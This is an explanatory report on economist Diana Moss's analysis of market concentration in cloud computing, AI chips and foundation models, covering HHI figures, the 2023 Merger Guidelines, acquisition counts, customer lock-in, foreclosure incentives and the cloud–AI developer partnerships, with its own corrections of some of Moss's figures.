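# Diana Moss on market concentration in cloud computing, AI compute and foundation models

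## Who is Diana Moss, and what have they written about AI markets?

Diana Moss is an economist who works on antitrust, the branch of law that deals with monopolies, mergers and collusion between competitors. Since 2023 they have directed competition policy at the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington. Their writing on AI markets grew out of work on cloud computing, the rental of computers and software over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two thirds of that market. These companies now also supply much of the computing power behind AI, and each has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers. Moss asks how these companies grew so large, and whether US officials should have blocked some of the acquisitions that helped them grow.

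Moss, who worked on electricity before technology, holds a doctorate from the Colorado School of Mines. They coordinated merger analysis at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission before joining the American Antitrust Institute, a nonprofit that promotes competition policy, in 2001. They became its president in January 2015, according to the Federalist Society's page *Diana Moss*, and stayed until 2023. The Progressive Policy Institute's page *Diana Moss* lists energy, agriculture, airlines and healthcare among their fields, as well as technology. Their recent work there, from August to November 2026, is mostly about railways, credit scoring, ticketing and general antitrust policy. Their writing most relevant to AI dates from 2022 to 2025.

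### The AI stack

People in the industry picture the long supply chain behind a chatbot's answer as a stack of layers, each resting on the one below. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, describe four layers in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025): chips, cloud computing, data and models, and applications. Counting data and models separately makes five.

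Chips are the bottom layer. A developer first trains a model, adjusting its internal numbers using a huge body of data, and then runs it to answer users, which is called inference. Both jobs require a vast number of simultaneous calculations. Ordinary processors are poor at this, so developers use specialised chips, mainly graphics processors designed by Nvidia and made by outside manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, ties customers to its hardware because it works only with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia estimated in May 2023 that four million developers were using it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also design AI chips, but customers can only rent time on them through the designer's own cloud.

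That rental business is the second layer. A cloud provider owns data centres and sells access to them as raw computing power, a ready-made environment for building software, or finished programs. An AI developer with no data centres of its own has to rent chips from a cloud provider.

Data comes next, followed by the foundation models that developers train on it. Foundation models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses. Applications, such as chatbots and coding assistants, are the part most people see.

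One company can work at several layers at once. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, builds the Gemini models and puts them into its own products. Economists call this vertical integration. (Moss also writes about a "cloud stack", which is something narrower: the computing, storage and application software inside the cloud layer alone.)

### Platform, cloud and applications

Moss's own analysis starts from the company and the businesses it combines. Moss calls the largest technology firms "digital ecosystems", an idea Moss developed in 2021 with Gregory Gundlach and Riley Krotz. *A New Paradigm for Antitrust in the Digital Sector* (Moss, 2025) gives the clearest short description. An ecosystem has a platform that brings together different groups, such as shoppers and sellers, or people searching and companies advertising. It also has cloud infrastructure, which stores and analyses the data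 these groups generate, and a set of applications around the platform, for payments, health, games and so on.

People who use the platform often provide personal data instead of paying money. The cloud uses that data to produce recommendations and targeted advertising, which bring in revenue and keep people from leaving. Each added application gives them another reason to stay and produces more data. In *Anticipating the Next Generation of Powerful Digital Players*, Moss and Hummel call the cloud the "engine" of this system.

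Amazon fits the description well, with its online shop, Amazon Web Services and many other services. Google has search, advertising and Google Cloud. Microsoft has the Azure cloud, LinkedIn and a large games business. Moss also counts Apple and Meta as ecosystems, though neither is among the big sellers of cloud services. IBM and Oracle sell cloud technology but have no comparable platform, so Moss puts them outside the model.

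Moss's categories fit the Chinese firms less well. *Is Merger Enforcement Keeping Up with the Cloud?* (Moss, 2024) lists Alibaba and Tencent alongside IBM as "dedicated" cloud competitors. But Alibaba runs enormous online marketplaces and Tencent runs WeChat, so both look like ecosystems by Moss's own three-part test.

It matters which firms belong, because their incentives differ. A company that sells cloud services and also runs a shop or a search engine might use its strength in one business to help the other. IBM has less to gain from that. In *The State of Cloud Technology Markets*, Moss (2023) expects such conduct to be more complex and harder to detect than ordinary abuses of market power. Moss also expects the mix of business models to complicate both merger and monopoly cases.

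Moss also thinks ecosystems tend towards dominance for reasons other than buying rivals. Large data centres cost less per unit of computing. A service may become more valuable as more people join it (a network effect), until nearly everyone uses the same one. A firm can learn from a small sample of users how much larger groups will behave. Moss admits that these effects are hard to separate from those of deliberate strategy. This matters because if scale and network effects alone would have produced a few giants, blocking their acquisitions would have changed less than one might hope.

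In this framework, AI is one of the tools the cloud uses to get value from user data. A company like Anthropic, which sells access to a foundation model and rents computing from Amazon and Google, has no obvious place in it. That isn't surprising for a framework from 2021, before ChatGPT, but it shapes Moss's later writing.

### The texts, from 2022 to 2025

In their January 2022 study, Moss and the economist David Hummel examined how digital companies grow. They collected about 500 of these companies, left out the five giants, and compared the rest with similar non-digital firms. The digital firms were worth more and bought more companies. Moss and Hummel wanted to find the next generation of powerful firms, but they also wrote that many of the giants' purchases were "arguably illegal". By 2025, Moss had partly moved away from that view.

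Moss's focus shifted to cloud computing in 2023. That spring the FTC asked for public comments on cloud providers' business practices, and on 21 June Moss submitted *Comments of the American Antitrust Institute* (Moss, 2023), a report on the market shares of the eight largest providers and the companies they had bought since 1995. Moss sorted the providers' deals by keyword and found that AI accounted for about 6 percent of their cloud acquisitions but 19 percent of their investments, where a firm puts in money without taking control. Moss tentatively suggests that the cloud companies were wary of buying AI specialists outright because nobody yet knew how AI would develop. This is a guess, but the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic also involved large investments without a takeover.

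Two later articles build on the report. The first, from August 2023, condenses it and says more about how the market's structure affects firms' incentives. The second, from March 2024, discusses how the Merger Guidelines that the federal agencies issued in December 2023 would apply to cloud deals. It describes generative AI as a heavy user of cloud computing. Moss expects that more competition among cloud providers would lower prices for AI customers and make it easier for them to switch.

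*In Search of a Competition Policy for the Digital Sector* (Moss, October 2024) widened the subject to digital competition policy as a whole. Moss counted almost 280 AI-related acquisitions made between 2005 and 2023 by the largest cloud providers and five other companies, most of them chip designers (Qualcomm, Meta, Intel, Nvidia and Genesys). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list of acquirers. The paper only briefly mentions official investigations into AI chips and into the cloud companies' stakes in AI developers.

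The only one of Moss's texts that is entirely about AI is a report she wrote with Abiel Garcia, David Kesselman, Samuel Miller and Fiona Scott Morton for the California Law Revision Commission, which was studying whether to change the state's antitrust law. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Antitrust Proposals Considered by California Law Commission* (2024), the commission added AI to the study late, after antitrust advocates complained that its earlier paper on technology platforms had left it out. The report, dated 1 October 2024, covers pricing algorithms, the conduct of dominant firms, consolidation and a possible digital regulator. The five did not all agree on the regulator, as a technology trade association pointed out in a letter that the commission attached to its *Third Supplement to Memorandum 2024-46* (2024). Moss and Hummel had called for a federal regulator of that kind in 2022,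 but no particular passage of the joint report can be assumed to be Moss's own opinion. The report had little direct effect. None of the recommendations that the commission's staff made in January 2025 was specific to AI, according to Morgan Lewis' *CLRC Staff Releases Recommendations for California Antitrust Law Reforms* (2025).

In the last of these texts, the "new paradigm" article of June 2025, Moss asks whether antitrust should keep judging competition mainly by prices in a narrow market at one moment, or give more weight to innovation over time.

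Moss writes far more about cloud computing than about chips or foundation models. Moss mentions chips briefly and discusses foundation models almost only as customers of the cloud or as something the cloud companies invest in. Moss says little about how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete as model developers.

### Market shares, mergers and the law

Moss's argument uses a few technical terms. A firm's market share is its percentage of total sales in a market, so it depends on how one defines the market. Economists measure the concentration of a whole market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give an HHI of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The index is 10,000 for a pure monopoly and 100 for a market of a hundred equal firms. A merger of two firms always raises it by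 twice the product of their shares, so if the two smallest firms in the example merged, the HHI would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400.

Until 2023, the US antitrust agencies called a market highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) was above 2,500. New guidelines that year lowered the threshold to 1,800. This explains an apparent change of tone in Moss's work, which describes a cloud market with the same HHI, about 1,700, as "moderately concentrated" in 2023 and just short of highly concentrated in 2024.

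A horizontal merger joins two competitors, as would happen if Google bought Oracle's cloud business. The usual worry is that customers lose a choice and prices rise. A vertical merger joins firms at different levels of a supply chain. In 2015, for example, Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs for a reported $370 million, and Annapurna now designs the AI chips in Amazon's cloud. The worry with vertical mergers is foreclosure, where the merged firm denies its rivals something they need or offers it on worse terms. Vertical mergers can also lower costs, because one firm no longer pays the other's markup. Some of the deals that trouble Moss fit neither type neatly, because a giant is buying a startup that isn't yet a competitor but might have become one.

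Section 7 of the 1914 Clayton Act covers all of these. It prohibits acquisitions whose effect, in the wording given by the legal publisher Mondaq, "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The word "may" allows officials to act on a likely threat before the harm occurs. Moss reads into this a preference for organic growth, meaning growth through a firm's own research and investment. That stretches the text a little, since it bars only harmful mergers, and Moss wrote elsewhere in 2024 that growth by acquisition is "not inherently problematic".

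A Section 7 review begins when companies planning a deal above a certain size notify both the FTC and the Department of Justice, as the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires. The companies must then wait, usually for 30 days, before they can complete the deal. Only one of the two agencies investigates, as the International Competition Network's *ICN Merger Notification and Procedures Template* (2021) explains. The agencies decide which one through a process they call clearance. The term is misleading, because a deal "cleared" to the FTC has been assigned to it for review, not approved.

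The agency then does a preliminary review. If it still has doubts, it issues a second request, which demands more documents and data. This opens an in-depth investigation and extends the companies' wait. The agency can then let the deal go through, negotiate changes, or challenge it in court. In July 2022, for instance, the FTC sued unsuccessfully to stop Meta from buying Within, the maker of a virtual-reality fitness app.

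Moss's challenge rate is the number of challenges as a percentage of the deals cleared to either agency. That total excludes deals that neither agency asked to examine and deals that the companies never had to report. The FTC's staff cite an earlier study in which the agency found 616 transactions that Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft did not have to report over about a decade, most of them worth between $1 million and $25 million.

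## How concentrated is the cloud market, and did acquisitions make it so?

Moss's fullest data on the cloud come from *The Cloud Technology Market* (Moss 2023), a June 2023 report to the FTC. According to the report, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 32 percent of worldwide revenue in 2022, Microsoft's Azure had 23 percent and Google Cloud had 10 percent. The next largest was Alibaba with 4 percent, followed by IBM and Salesforce with 3 percent each, and Oracle and Tencent with 2 percent each.

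Squaring these shares and adding them up gives the HHI:

1,024 + 529 + 100 + 16 + 9 + 9 + 4 + 4 = 1,695

AWS and Microsoft account for more than nine tenths of that total. The calculation leaves out the smaller firms that hold 21 percent of the market, but together they could add only about 42 points, because any firm with more than about 2 percent would be on the list.

That is well below the 2,500-point threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2010 Merger Guidelines, but only about 100 points below the 1,800-point threshold in the 2023 Guidelines.

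### Two mergers

A market's HHI can legally exceed 1,800. But if a merger would leave it above that line and raise it by more than 100 points, the agencies presume that the merger harms competition, and the companies have to show otherwise. *Out Over Their Skis?*, the law firm Linklaters' commentary on the July 2023 draft, traces the 1,800 line to the 1982 guidelines. The agencies also added a test for firms with more than 30 percent of a market, which included AWS.

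If AWS had bought a rival with 2 percent of the market, such as Oracle's cloud business, the HHI would have risen by 2 × 32 × 2 = 128 points to 1,823, just enough for the agencies to presume harm. Under the 2010 Guidelines, they might have looked into the same deal but would not have presumed harm.

Suppose AWS had bought a start-up with 0.1 percent of the market. The HHI would have risen by 2 × 32 × 0.1, or about 6 points. A start-up with no revenue yet would have added nothing. AWS could have bought twenty such 0.1 percent firms and added about 130 points in total, without any single deal coming close to 100. So a test based on market shares will nearly always miss the kind of purchase that worries Moss most, where a giant buys a small company that might have become a rival.

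Snyder's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement* (2026) says that one motive for the new Guidelines was the belief that the big platforms had become entrenched by buying hundreds of smaller firms. The agencies can therefore now object to a deal on other grounds, arguing that a start-up was likely to grow into a serious competitor or that a series of acquisitions does harm when taken together. In March 2024, Moss expected cloud deals to raise both issues. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2024) calls the new approach a major departure from the old one.

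The 2023 Guidelines remain in effect even though Democratic appointees wrote them. According to Vedder's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden Era Merger Guidelines*, Andrew Ferguson, as FTC chair under President Trump, rejected calls to replace them, and the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division agreed. *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), from the technology trade association ACT, confirms that they survived the change of administration. They may not have made much difference. Snyder found 41 deals that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft began between January 2024 and June 2026, and the agencies did not sue to block any of them.

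### Which market?

These numbers all depend on how the market is defined. In October 2024 Moss gave the top three firms 31, 25 and 11 percent of the US market, with an HHI of 1,750, but the chart she cites shows worldwide shares. In the same passage she values the US market at almost $700 billion. Synergy Research Group, whose estimates Moss used in 2023, puts a year of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at $313 billion in *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* (2024). The two figures must describe different markets, and the larger one probably includes a lot of ordinary software.

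Confusing the worldwide market with the US market could change the answer. Alibaba and Tencent sell mostly in China, so they don't help an American company much if it wants a cheaper cloud. Removing them from the 2022 figures and scaling up the other firms' shares gives an HHI of about 1,900, which is above the 2023 threshold for a highly concentrated market. This estimate is crude because the other firms' American shares may differ from their worldwide ones. Still, the US market may already have been highly concentrated when Moss was calling the worldwide market moderately concentrated.

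Defining the market more narrowly can also make it look more concentrated. In late 2024, Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 68 percent of the public cloud, where many customers share the same machines, and 64 percent of the wider market, which also includes clouds that a provider hosts for a single customer. Moss accepts that narrower markets could look different but does not calculate concentration for any of them.

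### Counting the acquisitions

Moss searched Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies and deals, to find out how the eight providers had grown. They had made about 1,100 acquisitions from 1995 to 2022. Moss classed about 480 of these as cloud deals, using keywords such as "cloud computing", "analytics", "database" and "machine learning".

Acquisitions picked up around 2002, peaked in 2015, and then fell steeply. The 2008 financial crisis slowed mergers across the economy but did not visibly slow these purchases. In the early 2000s, about four of the eight firms made most of the acquisitions, but by 2015 nearly all eight were active. Moss suggests that the companies were partly trying to catch up with rivals that had built their own technology.

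Moss used a similar search in 2024 to count almost 280 AI deals. These became more frequent from about 2011 and peaked in 2018–19. Acquisitions of all kinds by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, almost 900 in total, had peaked in 2014–15. Moss concludes that AI was a separate cycle of expansion.

These counts should be read with caution for several reasons. A keyword describes what the acquired company did, which may not be why the buyer wanted it. One of Moss's search terms, "information technology", fits almost any software firm and was also the most common category. Start-ups change how they describe themselves when a subject becomes fashionable, so some of the rise in the AI count after 2011 may reflect wider use of the label. The AI count also peaked several years before ChatGPT, so few of those deals can have been about foundation models as people now understand them. The 280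 can't be added to the 480, because an AI purchase by Google could be in both.

Counting deals also gives each one equal weight. Amazon's purchase of the chip designer Annapurna Labs counts the same as the purchase of a five-person start-up whose product the buyer shuts down a month later. The search may also have missed some big deals. Moss puts the largest cloud acquisitions at almost $20 billion, but IBM paid $34 billion in 2019 for Red Hat, whose software helps companies run programs across several clouds.

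Some of the prices are wrong. Moss wrote in 2023, and again in 2024, that Google bought the data analytics company Looker for $2.6 million. The price was $2.6 billion, as the headline in Moss's footnote shows. Moss also writes in both texts that Microsoft paid $9.3 billion in 2014 for Capptain, a French start-up that helped companies manage mobile apps. That is very hard to believe, because it would have been Microsoft's largest acquisition up to then, ahead of Skype at $8.5 billion, and the headline Moss cites mentions no price. Moss also writes in the 2023 report that cloud acquisitions were 1.5 times higher than all acquisitions, which is impossible because the first group is part of the second. These problems don't change the number of deals, but they are a reason to treat Moss's figures as approximate.

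### Did buying build the market?

In March 2024 Moss wrote that the cloud market "has grown largely through acquisition". The figures for individual firms don't fit this claim well, as Moss had noticed in 2023. The table compares each firm's share of the roughly 480 cloud acquisitions with its share of the market. The 2026 shares are Synergy's estimates, reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas 2026) in the trade publication CRN.

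| Firm | Share of cloud acquisitions, 1995–2022 | Market share, 2022 | Market share, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 27.4% | 10% | 16% |
| IBM | 20.0% | 3% | about 1% |
| Microsoft | 17.8% | 23% | 19% |
| Oracle | 14.9% | 2% | 4% |
| Salesforce | 9.1% | 3% | 2% |
| AWS | 6.2% | 32% | 26% |
| Alibaba | 3.2% | 4% | 4% |
| Tencent | 1.5% | 2% | about 1% |

AWS made about 30 cloud acquisitions in 27 years and led the market, while Google made about 130 and had a tenth of it. IBM and Oracle together made more than a third of the acquisitions but had only 5 percent of the market. Moss concludes that a firm's acquisitiveness "has little to do with" its position. The correlation between acquisitions and 2022 market share supports this, since it is close to zero (0.04). It rises to 0.43 without AWS, but seven firms are too few to prove much.

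AWS alone accounts for 1,024 of the 1,695 points in the HHI that Moss measured, or 60 percent, and by Moss's own account it mostly built its own cloud. This is a serious problem for the idea that acquisitions made the market concentrated. If the agencies had blocked every cloud acquisition since 1995, AWS would probably still have become the largest provider.

If Moss is right that other providers bought companies to catch up, then some of those purchases made the market less concentrated, and AWS might have been even further ahead without them. If six points of market share passed from AWS to Google, taking AWS from 32 to 26 percent and Google from 10 to 16, the HHI would fall by 192 points. Blocking the purchases that helped Google gain that share would have protected AWS's lead.

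A weaker version of the argument holds. An acquisition can harm competition without adding much to the buyer's market share, if the company it buys would otherwise have grown into a rival. Market shares can't show this, because a company that Google bought in 2012 has no share of its own in 2022. Moss also suggests that with stricter enforcement the big firms might have spent more on their own research and competed harder on innovation. That is plausible for Google and Microsoft, but much less so for AWS, which was already doing this. Moss writes that the role of weak merger control in shaping the market "warrants further study". That seems right, and researchers would have to follow particular start-ups to determine which had a real chance of taking customers from the big firms.

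### How stagnant is it?

Moss also says that the cloud market suffers from "structural stagnation", meaning that the same three firms stayed on top in the same order while the smaller ones remained small. But by Moss's own figures, the gaps between those three changed a great deal. Azure's market share grew by 20 percent a year from 2018 to 2022 and Google's by 21 percent, fast enough to double in about four years. IBM's shrank by 18 percent a year, so it more than halved.

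Cloud market shares have shifted since 2022, when AWS was more than three times the size of Google Cloud. By the third quarter of 2026, it was only about 1.6 times the size. The HHI for the 2026 shares is about 1,350, well below Moss's figure of 1,695.

Part of that fall comes from a change in 2024, when Synergy Research Group moved some of Azure's revenue from cloud infrastructure to software. This reduced Microsoft's share, so its 23 percent in 2022 and 19 percent in 2026 aren't directly comparable. But even if Microsoft still had 23 percent, the HHI would be only a little over 1,500. Most of the fall comes from AWS losing market share.

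The evidence better supports Moss on the three firms' combined share. Synergy Research Group's *Amazon, Microsoft & Google Grab the Big Numbers* (2021) reports that they had 63 percent of the market in the third quarter of 2021. Its *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows their share rising slightly, from 61 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in 2025. In 2026 it was 61 percent again. So Google has mostly been taking business from AWS, and customers who want to avoid all three firms have about as much of the market to choose from as they did five years ago.

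Cloud customers do have some new providers to consider. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out graphics processors for AI, went from almost nothing to the top ten in two years, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. By the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave and Anthropic each had 2 percent of the market, and SpaceX had 3 percent after buying the AI developer xAI. These firms got in once AI had created a huge demand for one particular kind of computing, although Moss had worried in 2023 that the big three's hold on the market could keep new firms out.

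They are still small, though. The largest provider outside the top three has 4 percent of the market, a quarter of Google's share, so Moss's prediction that none of the smaller firms would soon threaten the leaders has held up. Anthropic competes with Amazon and Google but also rents computing from both, so even if it takes market share from them, they receive some of what its customers pay.

### Building instead of buying

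In August 2023 Moss thought the great expansion of the cloud had "likely matured", but by October 2024 she was predicting that rising demand for cloud computing would bring "more cycles of growth through acquisition".

Demand rose, with worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure reaching $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twice what it had been two years earlier. Haranas reports that Google Cloud's revenue grew by 103 percent in a single year. But acquisitions seem to have slowed. Snyder found 41 deals by the five big platforms, or about 16 a year, while Moss's total of almost 900 for the same five firms averages about 30 a year since the mid-1990s. The two counts may use slightly different rules, but the difference is large.

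Amazon, Microsoft and Google have been building instead. Together they now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres and the chips inside them. A cloud provider that is short of AI computing can't get much more of it by buying software start-ups. So the growth through acquisitions that Moss measured had probably matured in 2023, but the cloud's overall expansion had not.

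Large acquisitions have continued. In 2025 Google agreed to pay $32 billion for Wiz, a cloud security company. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many of the newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that there will be consolidation. If he is right, Moss's forecast could still come true, with the largest clouds among the likely buyers. On the 2026 shares, an AWS purchase of CoreWeave would leave the HHI at about 1,450. That is well below the 1,800 line, so the agencies would need another reason to object.

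## How could control of chips, cloud and data entrench the largest AI firms?

Most AI deals barely change the HHI of the cloud market, so critics need another argument against them. They usually argue that a company with a strong position in one layer of the AI stack can use it to keep its customers or to weaken rivals in another layer. Moss's writing on the cloud describes several ways this could happen, though they don't all apply equally well to model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

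### Scale, data and users

A data centre requires a large investment before it serves any customers, so a provider with many customers can spread the cost and charge each of them less. Training a model has similar economies of scale, because it costs the same however many people use the model. Adam Cohen, OpenAI's chief of economic policy, gave California officials an estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra had cost more than $190 million to train. A cost of $190 million works out to $190 per user with a million users, but only $1.90 with 100 million. Cohen's slides, in the California Law Revision Commission's *Second Supplement to Memorandum 2024-46* (2024), also include an estimate that AI developers spend over 80 percent of the money they raise on computing.

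Moss also points to data externalities, which arise when one person's data reveals something about other people, so that a company can learn the preferences of millions from a sample. Moss sees this as an advantage for the big ecosystems, but it can also help rivals. If a sample is enough, a rival needs only a sample too, and a big firm's hundred-millionth user adds very little. This helps a newcomer only if it can get the sample. A start-up can collect public web pages, but it can't easily get a sample of Google's searches.

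Network effects are weaker for chatbots than for social networks, because a chatbot doesn't get much better for someone when their friends use it too. They matter more for chips. Programmers learn Nvidia's CUDA because so much existing software uses it, and the software they write gives other programmers more reason to learn it.

Growth in cloud computing and growth in AI also reinforce each other. AI developers need enormous amounts of computing power, and their payments help finance more data centres, which attract more developers. This favours companies that already own data centres, although CoreWeave's rise shows that the same demand can allow a newcomer to enter the market.

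### Keeping customers in

In March 2024 Moss picked out three sources of lock-in from the comments that cloud customers and companies had sent to the FTC. Some software licences make it hard to run a program on a rival's cloud. Customers pay exit fees to move their data out. Minimum-spend contracts commit a customer to buying a certain amount from one provider.

Minimum-spend contracts can deter customers from moving even part of their work to a rival cloud. Suppose a company needs $10 million of computing a year and has promised to spend all of it with one provider. If it moves a fifth of its work to a rival, it still owes the first provider the full amount, so it pays for that fifth twice. The rival would have to offer its service almost free to win that work.

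Moss cites complaints by Amazon and Google that Microsoft's licensing terms made it harder for British customers to leave Azure. Both compete with Microsoft, but the UK's competition authority also concluded in July 2025 that Microsoft's licensing harmed competition. Exit fees look less important since early 2024, when all three companies dropped them for customers who leave altogether.

Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, told the California Law Revision Commission that the engineering work of switching cloud providers may be a bigger obstacle than the fees. An ordinary business builds its systems around a provider's databases, security tools and other services, and would have to rebuild much of this elsewhere. Training an AI model depends less on these services, so developers can move it more easily and may be the customers least locked in. But Narechania added that being able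 to move doesn't help if no other provider has the hardware.

### When does it pay to refuse a rival?

The most serious worry is foreclosure. In *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, Slawson considers two kinds that could affect AI. Input foreclosure means keeping a rival from something it needs, such as chips or computing. Customer foreclosure means blocking a rival's access to buyers, as the owner of a phone's operating system might do by favouring its own assistant.

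An invented example, not Moss's, shows when input foreclosure would be profitable. A cloud company makes $20 million a year in profit from serving a rival model developer. The rival's customers would be worth $100 million a year to the cloud company if they all switched to its own model. If it refuses to serve the rival, it loses the $20 million but gains $100 million times the share of customers who switch, so refusing is profitable only if more than 20 percent switch.

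Now suppose there is an even chance that the rival finds another cloud and keeps all its customers. That halves the expected gain from refusing, so refusing is profitable only if more than 40 percent of its customers would switch when the rival can't move. If the chance of finding another cloud is 80 percent, refusing is never profitable.

A chip shortage makes foreclosure more profitable, even if the cloud market's HHI hasn't changed. The cloud company can rent the chips the rival would have used to somebody else. If that recovers $15 million of the lost profit, refusing the rival is profitable once more than 5 percent of the customers switch. The rival is also less likely to find computing capacity elsewhere.

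The example leaves out other AI developers, some of whom would leave a cloud company that cut off one of its rivals. The company might prefer a less visible tactic, such as giving the rival the newest chips a few months late. It would then keep most of the revenue, and the tactic would be much harder to prove.

### What merger law can reach

Moss connects these worries to seven of the eleven guidelines in the 2023 Merger Guidelines.

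| Guideline | Concern | Where it could arise in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Coordination between competitors | Partnerships to link clouds or adapt them for AI |
| 4 | Removing a possible future competitor | The purchase of a smaller rival |
| 5 | Limiting rivals' access to something they need | A deal that joins complementary layers of the cloud stack |
| 6 | Entrenching or extending a dominant position | A deal that helps a leading provider keep or widen its lead |
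| 7 | A trend towards consolidation | A deal in a market where firms are already combining |
| 8 | A series of acquisitions | Another purchase by a frequent buyer such as Google |
| 11 | Partial ownership | A stake that exposes a rival's information or weakens the incentive to compete |

Moss expects companies to reply that their mergers cut costs, through larger scale, better coordination or the removal of a supplier's markup. The Guidelines set strict conditions for this defence. The companies must show that the savings are impossible without the merger, can be verified, and benefit the same market that the merger might harm.

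But the Guidelines only help when there is a deal to review. A cloud company can write a restrictive licence or demand a minimum spend without a merger. Google already owns both a cloud and a family of models, so it could favour its own models without buying another company. Officials would have to challenge such conduct under monopoly law, where cases are usually slower and harder to win.

### Stakes instead of takeovers

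Guideline 11 matters because the cloud companies have mostly bought stakes in the leading AI developers. An early sign of this was the gap that Moss found in 2023 between AI's share of the cloud companies' acquisitions, 6 percent, and its share of their investments, 19 percent. Moss suggested caution as the reason, but it is also possible that the best developers were not for sale, or that the buyers thought a minority stake would attract less attention from officials. (The Clayton Act covers the purchase of part of a company too.)

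These figures are limited evidence. Six percent of about 480 cloud acquisitions is about 29 deals, whereas Moss counted almost 280 AI acquisitions a year later. The later count covers more buyers and isn't limited to cloud deals, but a tenfold difference suggests that the results depend heavily on the choice of keywords. Moss's counts also leave out the size of each deal.

FTC staff provided much better evidence in January 2025, when they published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies received equity or a share of revenue, along with certain rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud, so part of each investment was effectively an advance sale of computing. The partners also shared sensitive technical and financial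 information.

These terms match several of Moss's concerns. The spending commitments work like minimum-spend contracts, and Guideline 11 addresses this kind of information sharing. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and for other companies to get computing power and engineers. The study did not find that a cloud company had cut off a rival developer.

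The partnerships have since become much less exclusive. Within days of the study, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing and kept only a right of first refusal, which it surrendered in October 2025. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon the following month. That autumn, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips and to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which also invested in Anthropic.

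So no single cloud company could now easily shut out either developer, and under the example above, foreclosing them would probably be unprofitable. But they would still find it hard to leave. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services as part of the October agreement. A small start-up can't bargain with three giants at once, so the example still applies to it.

Anthropic uses chips designed by Google, Amazon and Nvidia, which makes it less dependent on Nvidia than most developers are. But Google and Amazon are also its investors, cloud providers and competitors. TSMC manufactures chips for all three designers, so a shortage at its factories could affect all of them.

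### The California report

Moss returned to these questions with Garcia, Kesselman, Miller and Scott Morton in their October 2024 report for the California Law Revision Commission. The commission had set up the group only in mid-2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Study Signals Potentially Significant Changes to California's Antitrust Laws* (2024). The group offered the legislature several options.

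One was to clarify how antitrust law applies when companies use algorithms to set prices, and another was a general law on the conduct of single firms. California's main antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, covers agreements between companies but not what one company does alone, so it doesn't apply to a cloud owner that refuses on its own to serve a rival. The state can sue under federal law, but the five thought a state law could be more effective. They wanted it to cover every industry, and argued that this would protect people and innovators "better than a law targeted only at digital platforms or AI". A letter from supporters of reform quotes the passage in the California Law Revision Commission's *First Supplement to Memorandum 2025-11* (2025).

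The most controversial option, which not all five supported, was a state regulator modelled on the European Union's Digital Markets Act. It could investigate markets where a few firms had become entrenched and would enforce rules set in advance. A critical letter from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, lists seven possible rules. For example, phone makers would have to allow rival app stores and give outside apps the same functions as their own, and search engines would have to rank results fairly. These rules could help an independent AI assistant reach customers on a phone. But none deals specifically with access to chips or cloud computing, where the example above suggests foreclosure could do the most damage.

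Narechania's slides for the same hearing, published by the California Law Revision Commission, examine each layer of the stack. Chip design, production and sales are highly concentrated, especially for graphics processors, and a dominant seller could make customers buy other products with its chips. Foundation models tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. Narechania expects more competition if larger models stop getting better and computing becomes cheaper. Otherwise, concentration will probably persist. Applications are plentiful, but a company that owns a model could copy the best ones or favour its own.

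Some advocates, such as Abell (2024) in *Comment to the California Law Revision Commission on AI and Competition*, welcomed a report that addressed AI directly, because the technology increasingly affects workers and renters.

### The case that AI markets are competitive

The industry replied that there was little to fix. In a letter to the California Law Revision Commission, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, cited a count of more than 250 foundation models from 94 companies since 2018, 57 percent of them with an open licence. That count has the same weakness as Moss's count of acquisitions, because it gives a model that almost nobody uses the same weight as GPT-4.

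The trade group also argued that scarce hardware was not a significant barrier to new developers. OpenAI too described competition as intense in its slides for the same hearing, but it said that demand for graphics processors was "far outpacing supply". OpenAI buys these chips on a huge scale, so its account is more convincing.

The industry has a better case on data. The trade group pointed to small models that need less data, and OpenAI listed public, licensed and computer-generated data among its sources. OpenAI and Anthropic both built leading models without first owning a search engine or a social network. Moss's argument about data therefore seems more relevant to advertising and recommendations than to training foundation models.

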